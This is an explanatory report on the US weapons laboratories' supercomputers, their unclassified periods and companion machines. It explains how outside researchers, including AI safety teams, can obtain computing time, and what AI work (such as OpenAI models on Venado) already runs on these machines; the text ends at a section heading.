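El Capitan therefore did not compute the library of simulations behind the 0.2-second forecast. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL caps SC25 with HPC leadership, major science advances and artificial intelligence* (2025) obscures this by calling the forecasting a breakthrough on El Capitan. The scaling result would matter more for tsunamis that cross an ocean, which need a much larger simulation.

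The forecast has also not been tested on a real earthquake. The team simulated a magnitude 8.7 earthquake, added 1% noise to the readings and assumed 600 sensors that have not been installed. They have since been trying the method with 175 sensors and modelling the 2011 earthquake in Japan.

#### Did the record run come before the move?

Yes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Tsunami Forecasting Goes Exascale* (2026) dates the record run to the early hours of 2 March 2025, 15 days before the move began. That date seems to conflict with England and colleagues, who listed Gordon Bell work for after the move.

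Both accounts can be right. England and colleagues did not name the entries, and El Capitan had a second Gordon Bell finalist that year, a simulation of rocket exhaust. The remaining work could have been for that entry, or it could have been smaller follow-up runs for either one. There is no sign that the record tsunami run took place on the classified network.

### Venado's year of unclassified science

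Venado is the most relevant case for AI research. Unlike Sequoia or Trinity, it was designed with AI in mind, and Los Alamos used it for unclassified science for about a year after its ribbon-cutting in April 2024.

One team, led by Danny Perez, trained machine-learning models to predict how atoms in a material push and pull on each other. The models learn from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are accurate but slow. On Venado, the team could run tens of thousands of these calculations a day and produce a new model within 24 hours. Without Venado, the calculations for each model would have taken weeks. In the longer term, the team and a German research centre aim to build a single model that can describe any material.

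By May 2025 Los Alamos was moving Venado to a classified network. Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing there, said this had always been the plan but it "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI". Los Alamos had also partnered with OpenAI, whose models it planned to run on Venado.

In an earlier article, Los Alamos National Laboratory had called Venado a "generalist" intended for both classified and unclassified work, in contrast to Crossroads. Los Alamos did not mention there that the unclassified work would end, so an outsider could easily have expected it to continue. Chadwick's account is compatible with the article if the two kinds of work were meant to happen one after the other. Los Alamos now plans an unclassified successor called Vision.

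Advances in AI made Venado more useful for open research but also made the weapons laboratory want it sooner for classified work. The same could happen to the weapons programme's other AI machines. But this is only one case, and Chadwick's explanation is a single sentence in a press article.

### Could an AI safety team have used one of these windows?

An outside group could have used the machine if someone at the laboratory had invited it. The tsunami project is the best-documented example. Stefan Henneking, its lead author, works at the University of Texas but had been an intern at Livermore. At a supercomputing conference in November 2024 he ran into Tzanio Kolev, who leads the Livermore software project that the tsunami code is built on, and Kolev suggested using El Capitan. The record run took place less than four months later.

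The team could move that fast because its software was nearly ready. Livermore had spent years adapting Kolev's software to GPUs under a Department of Energy programme, and the researchers practised on Tuolumne before using El Capitan. Early users of other machines had done similar work. The earthquake code on Sierra came out of a three-year porting project, and the teams on Trinity's second half had tuned their codes for its processors before the open period began.

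An AI safety team would probably have had less to prepare than the tsunami team, because it could have tested open-weight models with PyTorch. The version for El Capitan's AMD processors may have been rough in early 2025, but Livermore staff did run a large AI workload on the machine, a model that predicted more than 2,400 protein structures a second. Hardware failures would also have been less of a problem, because an interruption does little harm to an AI evaluation, whereas the tsunami team had to restart the whole simulation if one GPU failed.

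The team would also have needed a small share of the machine's time. One per cent of El Capitan's 119 days is about 313,000 node-hours, or 1.25 million processor-hours, which is enough for a substantial study of an open-weight model. The results would have stayed on the unclassified network, without the classification review and tape transfer that El Capitan's users face now.

The harder problem for outsiders would have been learning of the unclassified period in time and knowing someone who could offer them access. According to *Wrap up* (Salem, 2024), Livermore officials told reporters in December 2024 that El Capitan would become classified in mid-March, so an outsider who heard about it then had about three months. The laboratories mostly chose projects in physics, materials and biology, which their own staff already worked on. An AI safety project might have benefited from its public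 appeal, which was part of the reason Livermore chose the heart code.

The next flagship, Mission, may never be open to unclassified research, because Los Alamos plans to use it only for classified work. If the usual rotation holds, the flagship after that will go to Livermore, which opened Sequoia, Sierra and El Capitan to unclassified research before moving them to classified work. That machine is unlikely to arrive before about 2030.

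## Which unclassified machines stand beside the classified ones, and how large are they?

Tuolumne at Livermore is the largest unclassified machine that the three laboratories describe. It has the same design as El Capitan and a tenth as many nodes, and it is more than twice as fast as the retired flagship Sierra. Livermore runs 11 other unclassified machines, all much smaller. Los Alamos has a small unclassified copy of Crossroads and plans to add an AI machine called Vision in 2027 or 2028. Sandia has El Dorado, a third the size of Tuolumne, but does not specify which network it is on.

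### Why a laboratory buys a companion system

A companion system is a smaller machine that has the same design as a classified flagship but stays on an unclassified network. Laboratories buy companions mainly to prepare their software for the flagship. Adapting a weapons code to a new flagship takes years, and developers do some of that work in an unclassified environment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2023) explains in an account of Crossroads. They can change part of a program, test and fix it on the companion, then send the working version to the classified network.

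Doing all the debugging on El Capitan would be much slower, because its error messages would have to be reviewed for classification and carried out on tape before an engineer without a clearance could see them.

An unclassified companion machine doesn't remove every obstacle to working with outside engineers. In early 2020 the three laboratories began adapting their codes for El Capitan with AMD, which makes its processors, and HPE, which built it. Security rules prevented the laboratories from sending complete examples that reproduced a fault, so the companies' engineers had to work from descriptions of programs they had never seen. From November 2022, the laboratories held four events a year where the engineers worked beside the developers for several days. *The road to El Capitan and El Dorado* credits these events with much of the progress, although it appeared in the laboratory's own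 newspaper, Sandia Lab News.

University partners benefit too. The tsunami researchers, for example, practised on Tuolumne before their record run on El Capitan.

### The collaboration zone and the restricted zone

Livermore divides its unclassified network into two main zones. The collaboration zone serves most users, and the restricted zone holds smaller machines for work that needs extra protection. Classified information is forbidden in both.

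According to Livermore Computing, both zones can hold export-controlled files, meaning technical information subject to US legal limits on sharing with foreigners. Only the restricted zone can hold information about the reactors that power naval ships or unclassified controlled nuclear information, such as some details of how nuclear sites are protected.

The collaboration and restricted zones also differ in how users log in. Users can reach the collaboration zone from anywhere on the internet with a PIN and a code from an electronic token. To reach the restricted zone from outside the laboratory, they need a virtual private network and a different token. Users can log in from a restricted machine to a collaboration machine but not the other way round, according to Livermore Computing's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*.

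Livermore created the zones to make outside collaboration easier. Remote users had previously needed a virtual private network to reach any unclassified machine. In the bulletin announcing the change, Livermore Computing also described plans to admit citizens of countries that the US government treats as sensitive, but only to the collaboration zone. Access to the restricted zone would need special approval.

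Most AI safety experiments would fit in the collaboration zone, since open-weight models and test questions contain nothing the restricted zone is meant to protect. A test of whether a model reveals sensitive nuclear information might be an exception, because the model's answers could be too sensitive for the collaboration zone.

Livermore has installed El Capitan's design in all three environments, with El Capitan on the classified network, Tuolumne in the collaboration zone and RZAdams in the restricted zone. It did the same with the earlier test machines. Livermore Computing lists Tioga in the collaboration zone, RZVernal in the restricted zone and Tenaya on the classified network.

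### Tuolumne

Tuolumne has 1,152 nodes with four AMD MI300A processors each, or 4,608 in all. Livermore Computing gives its peak speed as 288.9 petaflops. It reached 208.1 petaflops on the benchmark used for the TOP500 ranking, according to Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list.

Tuolumne entered the TOP500 in tenth place in November 2024 and had fallen to 14th by June 2026. Two faster machines joined the list in November 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Hanggang, in South Korea, took 12th place, and its article *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists Lux, a new Department of Energy machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in 14th. Tuolumne is therefore 16th at best, while El Capitan stayed second.

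Three programmes share Tuolumne: ASC, Livermore's institutional computing programme (M&IC) and one that Livermore labels only "Bio". Livermore Computing's *Description of Facilities and Resources*, updated in March 2025, describes the machine as "completely dedicated to unclassified computing". Before Tuolumne was delivered, Livermore expected it to support open research in fields such as drug discovery, climate change and astrophysics, according to Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new TOP500 list*. However, Livermore Computing's 2026 guide for new users classes Tuolumne as an Advanced Technology System, a category it describes as dedicated to the largest calculations for stockpile stewardship. Some of Tuolumne's time therefore probably goes to unclassified work on weapons codes. None of these descriptions gives the programmes' shares.

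#### How many node-hours Tuolumne can supply

Tuolumne has 1,100 batch nodes for production work, plus eight nodes for logins and 44 for short tests. Running every hour of the year, the batch nodes would supply about 9.6 million node-hours (1,100 × 8,760). One per cent of that is about 96,000 node-hours, enough to keep 11 nodes busy all year.

The real total must be lower, because the machine stops for maintenance and some nodes sit idle between jobs. Lux has just over 500 nodes and could supply about 4.4 million node-hours a year if it ran constantly, but Tom's Hardware puts its annual supply at 3.5 million, or about 80%. As a rough guide, the same proportion would give Tuolumne about 7.7 million.

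#### Whether a very large AI model would fit

Tuolumne has ample memory for the largest open-weight models. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training, and a computer normally keeps all of them in memory while the model runs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes. A Tuolumne node has 512 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two nodes, and its parameters would nearly fill them.

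Two nodes would be a very tight fit. The GPU and CPU cores share the same memory, so the operating system, the program and the model's working space, which grows with the amount of text being handled, would all have to fit in the remaining 24 gigabytes. Three or four nodes would be more realistic. At two bytes per parameter, which preserves more precision, the weights alone would fill nearly all the memory of four nodes.

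At four nodes per copy, Tuolumne's batch nodes could hold 275 copies of the one-byte model at once, which would suit a large evaluation.

Training a model takes more memory than running it. A common method stores four numbers for every parameter: its value, the latest correction to it and two running averages of past corrections. At four bytes each, a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, which takes at least 32 nodes, or about 3% of the batch nodes. A research team would be far more likely to run out of node-hours than memory.

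### Livermore's other unclassified machines

Lassen, Sierra's unclassified companion, no longer runs. Livermore Computing scheduled its retirement for 30 September 2025, together with Sierra and RZAnsel, a small machine of the same design in the restricted zone. Gonsiorowski confirmed to users on 14 October that all three had been retired. Older descriptions that list Lassen as available are out of date.

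Tuolumne is more than 12 times as fast as Lassen, which had a peak speed of 23 petaflops. The weapons programme's gain from Sierra to El Capitan was even larger, so Tuolumne has 10% of El Capitan's peak speed, while Lassen had about 18% of Sierra's.

In its current list, Livermore Computing has 12 unclassified machines. The table leaves out two restricted-zone clusters with peaks below 0.3 petaflops.

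| Machine | Zone | Nodes | Main processors | Peak, petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuolumne | Collaboration | 1,152 | 4 AMD MI300A per node | 288.9 |
| Dane | Collaboration | 1,544 | Intel, no GPUs | 10.7 |
| Tioga | Collaboration | 32 | AMD MI250X GPUs | 5.8 |
| Matrix | Collaboration | 30 | Nvidia H100 GPUs | 4.0 |
| Mammoth | Collaboration | 69 | AMD, no GPUs | 0.3 |
| Corona | Collaboration | 121 | 8 AMD MI50 GPUs per node | Not listed |
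| RZAdams | Restricted | 128 | 4 AMD MI300A per node | 32.1 |
| RZVernal | Restricted | 38 | AMD MI250X GPUs | 6.9 |
| RZHound | Restricted | 386 | Intel, no GPUs | 2.7 |
| RZVector | Restricted | 16 | Nvidia H100 GPUs | Not listed |

RZAdams is the second-fastest unclassified machine at Livermore. It ranked 72nd in the world in November 2025, according to its manufacturer, HPE (2025). ASC is the only programme that supports it. Developers can use RZAdams to prepare El Capitan codes that involve information barred from Tuolumne, so it is a poor candidate for outside research.

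Dane is the main general-purpose cluster in the collaboration zone, and ASC and the institutional programme share it. Its 1,496 batch nodes could supply up to 13.1 million node-hours a year, more than Tuolumne could. But a Tuolumne node has about 36 times the peak speed of a Dane node, so node-hours from different machines can't be meaningfully added together. Dane also has no GPUs, so it is poorly suited to running large AI models.

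Matrix, installed in 2025, has the hardware most familiar to AI researchers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists it as having 112 Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would need at least four of Matrix's 26 batch nodes, so only a few copies could run at once. Matrix would be more useful for smaller models or for software that runs only on Nvidia chips.

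The unclassified machines account for about 11% of Livermore's peak computing speed. In the current list, their peaks total about 352 petaflops, compared with 2,911 for the classified machines. Tuolumne provides 82% of the unclassified total. Excluding the restricted zone lowers the unclassified share to about 9.5%. These figures omit Corona and RZVector, for which Livermore lists no peak, and the new Lynx cluster, but all three are too small to change the result much.

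Livermore Computing calculated an unclassified share of 11.9% in an older summary that still counted Sierra and Lassen, so retiring those two machines changed the share little. These percentages measure hardware speed, not how much time outside researchers receive, which depends on how Livermore divides the machines among its own users.

### Los Alamos: Rocinante, Vision and Veritas

Los Alamos National Laboratory calls Rocinante a "mini-me" version of Crossroads but does not give its size. System administrators use an even smaller machine, Razorback, to test upgrades before installing them on the larger ones. Ordinary users cannot log in to Razorback. Crossroads has no GPUs, so a copy of it would be of little use for AI research.

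Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced Vision in October 2025 alongside Mission, the next classified flagship. It described Vision as an unclassified successor to Venado with AI capabilities similar to Mission's. The laboratory intended Vision for Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a scheme under which a laboratory funds research that its own staff propose. The projects would cover materials, energy, nuclear science and biomedicine. The plan does not include outside researchers.

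Los Alamos originally expected Vision to be running in 2027. In July 2026 it wrote that the full deployment of Mission and Vision would follow "in 2027 and 2028", without giving each machine its own date, so Vision may or may not have slipped to 2028. According to the 2025 announcement, both machines depended on future funding from Congress.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) adds a third machine, Veritas, which will arrive alongside Mission and Vision. The laboratory's institutional computing programme will run Veritas for Laboratory Directed Research and Development, the same purpose the earlier announcement gave for Vision. Los Alamos doesn't explain how Veritas and Vision will divide this work or which network Veritas will use.

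Vision's size is unknown because neither announcement gives its number of processors. Los Alamos expects each of its Nvidia Rubin GPUs to have more than 12 times the AI performance of a GPU in Venado. If that holds, a little over 200 of them would match the AI performance of all 2,560 GPUs in Venado. AI performance is measured in low-precision arithmetic, and the gain for a 64-bit physics simulation could be quite different.

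Los Alamos has announced no other unclassified replacement for Venado, so its researchers may go two or three years without a large unclassified AI machine.

### Sandia: El Dorado

El Dorado has 384 nodes of the same design as El Capitan's, with 1,536 MI300A processors in total. At El Capitan's peak speed per node, its peak would be about 96 petaflops. It ranked 20th in the world in November 2024 but had dropped out of the top 20 by June 2026, when the 20th-placed machine scored 137.4 petaflops.

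Andrew Younge, a supercomputing manager at Sandia, called El Dorado an "extra-large on-ramp" for preparing Sandia's codes for El Capitan. Machines for that purpose are usually small, but because El Dorado is large, Younge also expected it to handle some of Sandia's regular production work and, to a limited extent, experiments on the computer system itself. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's El Dorado supercomputer ranked 20th fastest in world* describes no users from outside Sandia.

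The laboratory does not name El Dorado's network there, and neither does Sandia Lab News. Its place in the TOP500 doesn't show whether it is unclassified, because El Capitan, a classified machine, is on the list too. El Dorado's role doesn't show this either, because Livermore prepared codes for El Capitan on early test machines in its two unclassified zones and on its classified network. If El Dorado is unclassified, it adds about a third to the computing speed that Tuolumne provides, but Sandia has described no way for outsiders to use it.

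## How does an outside researcher get time on the unclassified machines?

Most outside researchers can get time on Livermore's unclassified machines only by working with someone at the laboratory. The exceptions are universities in the NNSA's academic alliance, and the last call for those closed in September 2024. Livermore has no open call through which researchers without a contact there could propose AI safety research. Its largest competition for computing time, the Computing Grand Challenge, is for Livermore scientists, although their teams can include outsiders.

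As on El Capitan, every user needs both an account and a bank.

| Who | How they get an account | How they get time |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore staff | Request it themselves | Their programme, an internal research grant or the Grand Challenge |
| Los Alamos and Sandia staff | Use a request form shared by the three laboratories | Mainly through ASC |
| Universities in the academic alliance | Use the same shared form | A fixed share of Tuolumne and Dane |
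| Other collaborators | A Livermore host requests it | The host's project |
| Projects with outside funding | Through the Livermore project | Buy it |

### Getting an account

Livermore Computing asks new users to take an online training course and obtain a laboratory username. An outside collaborator's Livermore host has to request the username. The host also requests the account and specifies which machines the collaborator may use. Once Livermore approves the request, the user receives a token that generates one-time passwords.

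Researchers at alliance universities don't need a host. An agent at their own university certifies their identity, citizenship and reason for access, and an agent at Livermore puts the request through the laboratory's internal process. *Computer Resource Team (CRT)* (Fahey and Sena, 2025) describes the same procedure for accounts at Los Alamos and Sandia. Livermore's account page still lists the nine universities from the alliance's previous round, six of which are not in the current one.

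Academics without a contact at Livermore have little guidance on how to get time on its machines. Livermore Computing tells academic collaborators to ask their contact at the laboratory or the help desk, and refers companies to its HPC Innovation Center. The Department of Energy's civilian computing programmes, by contrast, take proposals from universities and companies, as in the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026).

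### Extra steps for non-US citizens

A collaborator who is not a US citizen also needs a Livermore host to file a visitor form with the laboratory's security organisation. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Allocations*, foreign nationals must also have an approved computer security plan before they can use any of the laboratory's machines. Alliance members use the shared form, but Fahey and Sena warn that requests from foreign nationals take longer.

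The rules are stricter for citizens of countries the US government considers sensitive, including China. Livermore does not routinely let them use the large machines on its internal unclassified network, which it calls "yellow". They can ask for access to some computers on a more open "green" network. Where it sets out these rules, Livermore does not explain how the colours correspond to the collaboration and restricted zones. It earlier planned to admit such users to the collaboration zone, where Tuolumne is, so a team with a Chinese member should ask Livermore about that person's access before applying.

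This problem is at least 20 years old. Carnes, McCoy and Seager (2006) reported in *2005 White Paper on Institutional Capability Computing Requirements* that Livermore had been unable to let these researchers onto its unclassified network. They proposed a shared data store on the green network so that both sides could analyse the same results. Livermore Computing still listed a "Green Data Oasis" for international research groups in March 2025. A team member who could not log in to Tuolumne might be able to work on its output there.

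### The academic alliance

The NNSA funds university research centres in large-scale simulation through its Predictive Science Academic Alliance Program (PSAAP). These centres have the most reliable outside access to Livermore's unclassified machines because their grants include computing time.

The call for the current round, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Predictive Science Academic Alliance Program IV* (2024), was open only to US universities that award doctorates. Lead investigators had to be US persons, a legal category broader than citizens, and the NNSA had to approve any foreign person who took part. All the work had to be unclassified. The NNSA expected to spend about $20 million a year and to fund no more than nine centres.

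Universities that receive the grants must pay at least 10% of the cost. Every graduate student on the grant must spend ten weeks at one of the three weapons laboratories, and postdocs and research staff funded half-time or more must spend a week there each year. The alliance is partly a recruitment scheme, and it would not make sense for a university to join just for the computing.

An AI safety proposal could have fitted parts of the 2024 call. The call's topics of interest included attacks on machine-learning systems and ways to assess whether AI is credible and trustworthy. The smaller type of centre, which could receive $0.5 million to $1 million a year, did not have to tie its methods to a physics application. The NNSA ruled out some subjects as a centre's main discipline, including climate, protein dynamics and tsunamis. El Capitan's best-known unclassified result is in tsunami forecasting.

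In September 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose nine universities for its Predictive Science Academic Alliance programme. Florida, MIT, Michigan, Oregon State and Virginia were chosen for large centres, and Brown, Michigan State, New Mexico and the University of California at San Diego for small ones (*NNSA Announces Selection of the next round of Predictive Science Academic Alliance*, 2025). Several of the centres use machine learning to speed up simulations, but none has a title that suggests AI safety research. The programme runs until 2030. The NNSA issued the last call about 16 months before it announced the winners, so the next call may come in about 2029.

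#### How much time the alliance gets

Fahey and Sena list each university's share of Tuolumne for fiscal year 2026 in core-hours. A core-hour is one conventional processor core used for one hour. Each Tuolumne node has 96 such cores, so the shares convert as follows.

| Group | Core-hours a month | Node-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| A typical large centre, such as Florida | 616,000 | 77,000 |
| A typical small centre, such as Brown | 193,000 | 24,000 |
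| All nine centres | 4,083,000 | 510,000 |

The nine centres together have about 5% of Tuolumne, and they also have time on Dane, the cluster without GPUs. Six universities from the previous round kept another 1.5% of Tuolumne, but Livermore planned to reduce their time from mid-September 2025 and end it after December unless the programme approved an extension.

A centre can sometimes use more than its share. In June 2025 the alliance used 126% of its allocation on Dane. Members can also request a priority run that exceeds the normal job limits. According to the PSAAP Computer Resource Team's *PSAAP III CRT Overview* (2020), such a run could take up to a full machine, usually at a weekend. Livermore Computing requires members to justify each request by the run's priority to the programme.

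Universities get the time for research the NNSA funds. When the previous round began, Livermore promised them access for their "funded PSAAP III research", according to the Department of Energy's *LLNL to Provide Supercomputing Resources to Universities Selected by NNSA Advanced Simulation* (2020). A safety researcher at MIT therefore could not expect to use MIT's share for an unrelated project.

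### Calls for other particular groups

The University of California, which helps to manage Livermore and Los Alamos, sometimes funds joint projects with them. Its *Artificial Intelligence Science at Scale* (2024) offered about $6 million over three years for one project in each of three fields: complex physical systems, biology and materials. Each team had to include at least three of the university's campuses and a partner at one or both laboratories.

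The call invited work on reducing false statements by large AI models and on explaining how the models reach their results, both of which interest safety researchers. But each project had to serve one of the three scientific fields, and the call did not allow partners from outside the University of California. The laboratories could let projects use their facilities, although the university did not promise any particular amount of computing. That competition ended in April 2025. The next year's call, the University of California's *UC Multicampus-National Laboratory Collaborative Research and Training Awards* (2025), was about fusion.

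Companies have a more regular opportunity. In April 2026 Livermore invited applications to High-Performance Computing for Energy Innovation, a Department of Energy programme that pairs national laboratories with US manufacturers and organisations that support them. Govly's *DOE Solicitation* (2026) gives a deadline one month later. A manufacturer with no previous contact at Livermore could apply, but an AI safety group would not qualify unless it supported manufacturers.

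### Research grants inside Livermore

An outside researcher can also share in time that a Livermore scientist wins with an internal research grant. These grants come from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, the scheme that Los Alamos intends Vision to serve. Livermore scientists ask for supercomputer time when they submit a research proposal, and the allocation lasts as long as the project. They can ask for more at any time, but Livermore considers such requests at the start of the next financial year.

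AI safety now fits the laboratory's stated priorities for these grants. The *LLNL 2026 Investment Strategy for Science and Technology* (2026) supports the call for proposals for the 2027 fiscal year. In it, Patricia Falcone, Lawrence Livermore's deputy director for science and technology, mentions partnerships with academic colleagues and lists "trustworthy and safe AI systems" among the laboratory's AI goals. That goal could cover work from reliable control of laboratory equipment to tests of whether a chatbot deceives its users, and the laboratory may mostly mean the former. Still, it gives a Livermore scientist a reason to propose a joint project with a safety group.

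For a project lasting several years, an internal grant may be better than a Grand Challenge award because the scientist does not have to compete for computing time every year, but the research itself must first win funding.

### Buying time

Livermore also sells time on the machines supported by its institutional computing programme, including Tuolumne and Dane. A project can buy a block of time and use it until it runs out, or help pay for a machine and keep a share of it for the machine's whole life. The laboratory describes the second option as the cheapest way to get computing over the long term.

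Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory sells time on its unclassified machines to projects at the laboratory, including those with outside collaborators and those that an outside organisation pays Livermore to carry out. Livermore Computing's 2025 description is slightly broader and can be read as letting the collaborators buy time themselves. In either case, the buyer is already working with the laboratory.

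Livermore does not publish its prices for computer time and asks interested researchers to contact a member of staff. A safety organisation with a grant therefore cannot compare Livermore's prices with a commercial cloud provider's without asking. Buying time would at least avoid the wait for a yearly competition, and would suit an organisation that already had a Livermore partner and some money.

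### The Computing Grand Challenge

The Computing Grand Challenge is a yearly competition for time on Livermore's unclassified machines. Livermore has run it for 20 years, according to *Computing Grand Challenge Program for Open Science* by Hill, Pankajakshan and colleagues. Only the laboratory's own principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects, compete for awards, but outsiders can join their teams.

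Livermore already had a similar competition in 2005 for Thunder, a machine it reserved for about ten ambitious projects at a time. Carnes and colleagues quoted a users' group complaining that a number of very good projects had received no time on it. The laboratory opened the competition more widely in 2006, according to *A Grand Way to Visualize Science*, an article in Livermore's own magazine, Science & Technology Review.

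Carnes and colleagues also proposed a separate competition for projects led jointly by an outside scientist and a Livermore scientist. The outside team would have to be first-rate, and its work would need a reasonable prospect of leading to new research groups at Livermore. The laboratory does not appear to have adopted the idea, which would have come closer to an application route for outsiders than anything it offers now.

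#### How Livermore chooses the projects

Experts from inside and outside the laboratory review the proposals. They consider the importance of the science and of the computing method, the quality of the computing plan, how well the project fits Livermore's scientific strategy, and how well the applicant did with earlier Grand Challenge awards. They also look at the quality and extent of external collaborations, so a strong university partner can improve a Livermore scientist's chances.

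That last criterion probably favours scientists who have won before. Pavlos Vranas, a Livermore physicist, led one of the top projects chosen in November 2010 and another in 2025. An AI safety team might do better to join an experienced applicant than to rely on a newcomer.

Outside partners are common and can come from abroad. Vranas's 2010 team had members from Yale, Columbia and three other universities. Other winners that year worked with Oxford, Munich and a Canadian physics laboratory.

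The 2025 project topics listed by Hill and colleagues include no studies of AI systems. The top five projects covered metal deformation, a vaccine or drug against a pathogen, atomic nuclei, the atmospheres of distant planets and particle physics. Several winners used machine learning as a tool for other sciences. An AI safety proposal would be unusual, though the published criteria don't exclude it.

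#### How much time Livermore awards

In 2025 the five top-tier projects each received 100,000 to 200,000 node-hours, and 17 second-tier projects each received 25,000 to 50,000. Hill and colleagues put the year's total at more than 5 million node-hours across Tuolumne, Lassen, Dane and Ruby.

These figures do not add up, because five awards of 200,000 and 17 of 50,000 make only 1.85 million. The limits may apply to each machine separately, which would give a total between 3.7 million and 7.4 million across the four machines. Hill and colleagues do not explain the difference.

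They also express the total as 61 petaflops of sustained speed. If that is the average speed the awards could sustain for a year, it is about a quarter of the four machines' combined speed on the TOP500 benchmark. This rough estimate suggests that the Grand Challenge controls several times as much computing as the academic alliance does.

Livermore does not appear to have published the results of a 2026 round. Since 2025, it has retired Lassen and removed Ruby from its list of machines. Prospective applicants should ask which machines are available and when the next call opens.

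### A worked example: an interpretability team

Suppose a university team wants to study how a large open-weight model represents truth and falsehood internally. It finds a Livermore scientist who works on trustworthy AI, and the scientist applies to the Grand Challenge as principal investigator, with the university team as collaborators. The project wins 200,000 node-hours, the most that a top-tier project received in 2025.

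If the team uses its whole allocation on Tuolumne, where each node has four processors, it gets 800,000 processor-hours, or 200,000 node-hours. That is about 2% of the 9.6 million node-hours that Tuolumne's batch nodes could supply in a year, or nearer 3% if the machine is available about 80% of the time. It is also more than twice the Tuolumne time that a typical large alliance centre receives.

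A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, runs comfortably on four nodes. The award would be enough to run five copies all year, with some time left over. A team that wanted results sooner could run many more copies for a few weeks instead.

Storage could be a tighter limit than computing. Interpretability researchers often record the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). At two bytes per number, a full recording takes about 1.3 megabytes per token. Fahey and Sena report an archive quota of 300 terabytes for alliance users in the 2025 financial year, which would hold full recordings of about 230 million tokens. To process more text than that, a team would have to save only a few layers, or analyse the numbers as it went and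 discard them.

The team would work under these conditions:

- The Livermore scientist leads the project and holds the award. If that person left the laboratory, the university team would have no allocation of its own to fall back on.
- Every member needs an account. The award does not include one, and members from abroad need the extra approvals.
- The award lasts a year. Existing projects have to submit a new proposal to continue, and the reviewers consider how the last award went.
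- A job on Tuolumne could use up to 256 nodes for 12 hours when England and colleagues described the limits in March 2025. A job of that size uses 3,072 node-hours, so the award would pay for 65 of them. Livermore does not appear to have published a newer limit, and Tuolumne was still in an early test phase in March 2025, so the figure may have changed. Users can ask the help desk for larger or longer jobs.
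- Livermore may ask to see the results before publication if the team has used pre-release software.

#### Review before publication

Livermore asks to review work done with pre-release software, including reports and presentations, but Livermore Computing does not require users to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The review request matters to safety researchers, who may find something unwelcome and want to publish it quickly.

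Livermore Computing does not say why it requires the review, how long it takes, or what happens if reviewers object. Because the review depends on the use of pre-release software, it is most likely meant to protect the manufacturers, for example from published speed measurements of unfinished products. A paper on how a model represents falsehood probably would not raise that concern. A team could further reduce the risk of an objection by asking which software is still in testing and using finished versions where it can.

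Grand Challenge winners report more than 190 key publications and invited talks from the program, so its work regularly reaches the public. But that work is in the physical and biological sciences, and it shows little about how Livermore would treat a contentious finding about AI.

### Los Alamos and Sandia

Los Alamos and Sandia do not appear to have published current rules for outside collaborators seeking time on their unclassified machines. Both take account requests through the form that alliance universities use, and Sandia requires training before processing a request. But the alliance's current computing allocations are all at Livermore. In 2020 the alliance's guide also described how to request special runs at Los Alamos, so universities had some access there in the previous round.

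Sandia National Laboratories once had a small cluster for outside collaboration called Ebird, according to old Sandia slides. The 383-node machine was on a separate "External Collaborative Network" and could be used by approved foreign nationals. It ran at 5.5 teraflops, about 2% of the speed of a single Tuolumne node. Sandia does not appear to have announced a modern equivalent. A researcher who wants to work with either laboratory would have to find a collaborator there and ask.

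### Could the laboratories open their machines quickly?

The best available precedent for opening the unclassified machines to outsiders at short notice is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the White House announced in March 2020. Government laboratories (including Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia), universities and companies offered supercomputer time for research on the virus. Researchers applied through a central website instead of finding a host at each laboratory.

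An older version of Livermore Computing's page for directing different groups of users has an entry for "COVID-19 collaborators", separate from the academic and industry entries. The current version doesn't, so the laboratory seems to have recognised a new group of outside users for the pandemic and dropped it afterwards.

The page does not record which machines those collaborators used, how much time they received or how long they waited for an account. The waiting time would be most useful to anyone proposing a similar scheme for AI safety, because Livermore would have had to find hosts for strangers and approve them, including any from abroad. The consortium also had White House support and a purpose that few people disputed. Without a similar government instruction, Livermore would have much less reason to make an exception for AI safety researchers.

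## What AI and AI safety work already runs on these machines?

The weapons laboratories run a lot of AI on these machines, but little of it appears to be AI safety research. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on Venado for classified work. The NNSA has tested whether Anthropic's models give out nuclear weapons information, apparently without using a supercomputer. Livermore staff publish a few unclassified papers a year on AI safety, but no such paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to credit a Livermore machine.

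### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install reasoning models from OpenAI, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on Venado. By August 2025, after Venado moved to the classified network, it was running o3, according to the laboratory. NNSA (2025) named only the model family, the "o-series", in its version of the announcement. Neither appears to have announced a newer model since, but the laboratory could change models without telling the public.

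Los Alamos named two uses for Venado on the classified network: studying how plutonium ages, which is ordinary stockpile stewardship, and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". The second could mean stopping AI models from helping someone make a pathogen, which would be AI safety research, or it could mean defending against the pathogens themselves. The laboratory does not say which.

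Before the Venado agreement, Los Alamos had worked with OpenAI on projects that the lab says improved AI safety and assessed the reasoning of o1, an earlier model. A Los Alamos division was studying how biologists could use GPT-4o safely, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Under the Venado agreement, OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review some uses and advise on AI safety. These announcements contain no results, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety work the partnership has produced.

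Venado runs the model on its own GPUs, so OpenAI must have supplied a copy of the model's parameters, which it does not release publicly. This gives government researchers an unusual opportunity, in principle, to study the internal workings of a leading company's model as well as its answers. Los Alamos has not described any such research, and its agreement with OpenAI may not allow it.

### Testing whether Claude gives out nuclear weapons information

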